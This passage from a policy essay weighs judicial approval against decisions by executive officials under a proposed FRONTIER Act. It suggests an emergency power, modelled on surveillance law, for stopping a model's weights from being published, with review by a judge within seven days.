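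Judges should also be compared with the officials who would otherwise decide. Lutnick ran a Wall Street brokerage before he became Commerce Secretary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. Treasury Secretary Bessent was reportedly the contact for Amazon's concerns, although he did not oversee AI testing, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). A judge knows no more about AI than these officials do, but has to hear both sides and explain the decision.

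Requiring a judge's approval first is riskiest when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can undo the publication if approval comes too late. In an emergency, surveillance law lets the attorney general start surveillance without a court order but requires him to apply for one within seven days. If Congress had given the Commerce Secretary a similar power, he could have stopped Fable on the afternoon of June 12 but would have had to defend the decision before a judge by June 19.
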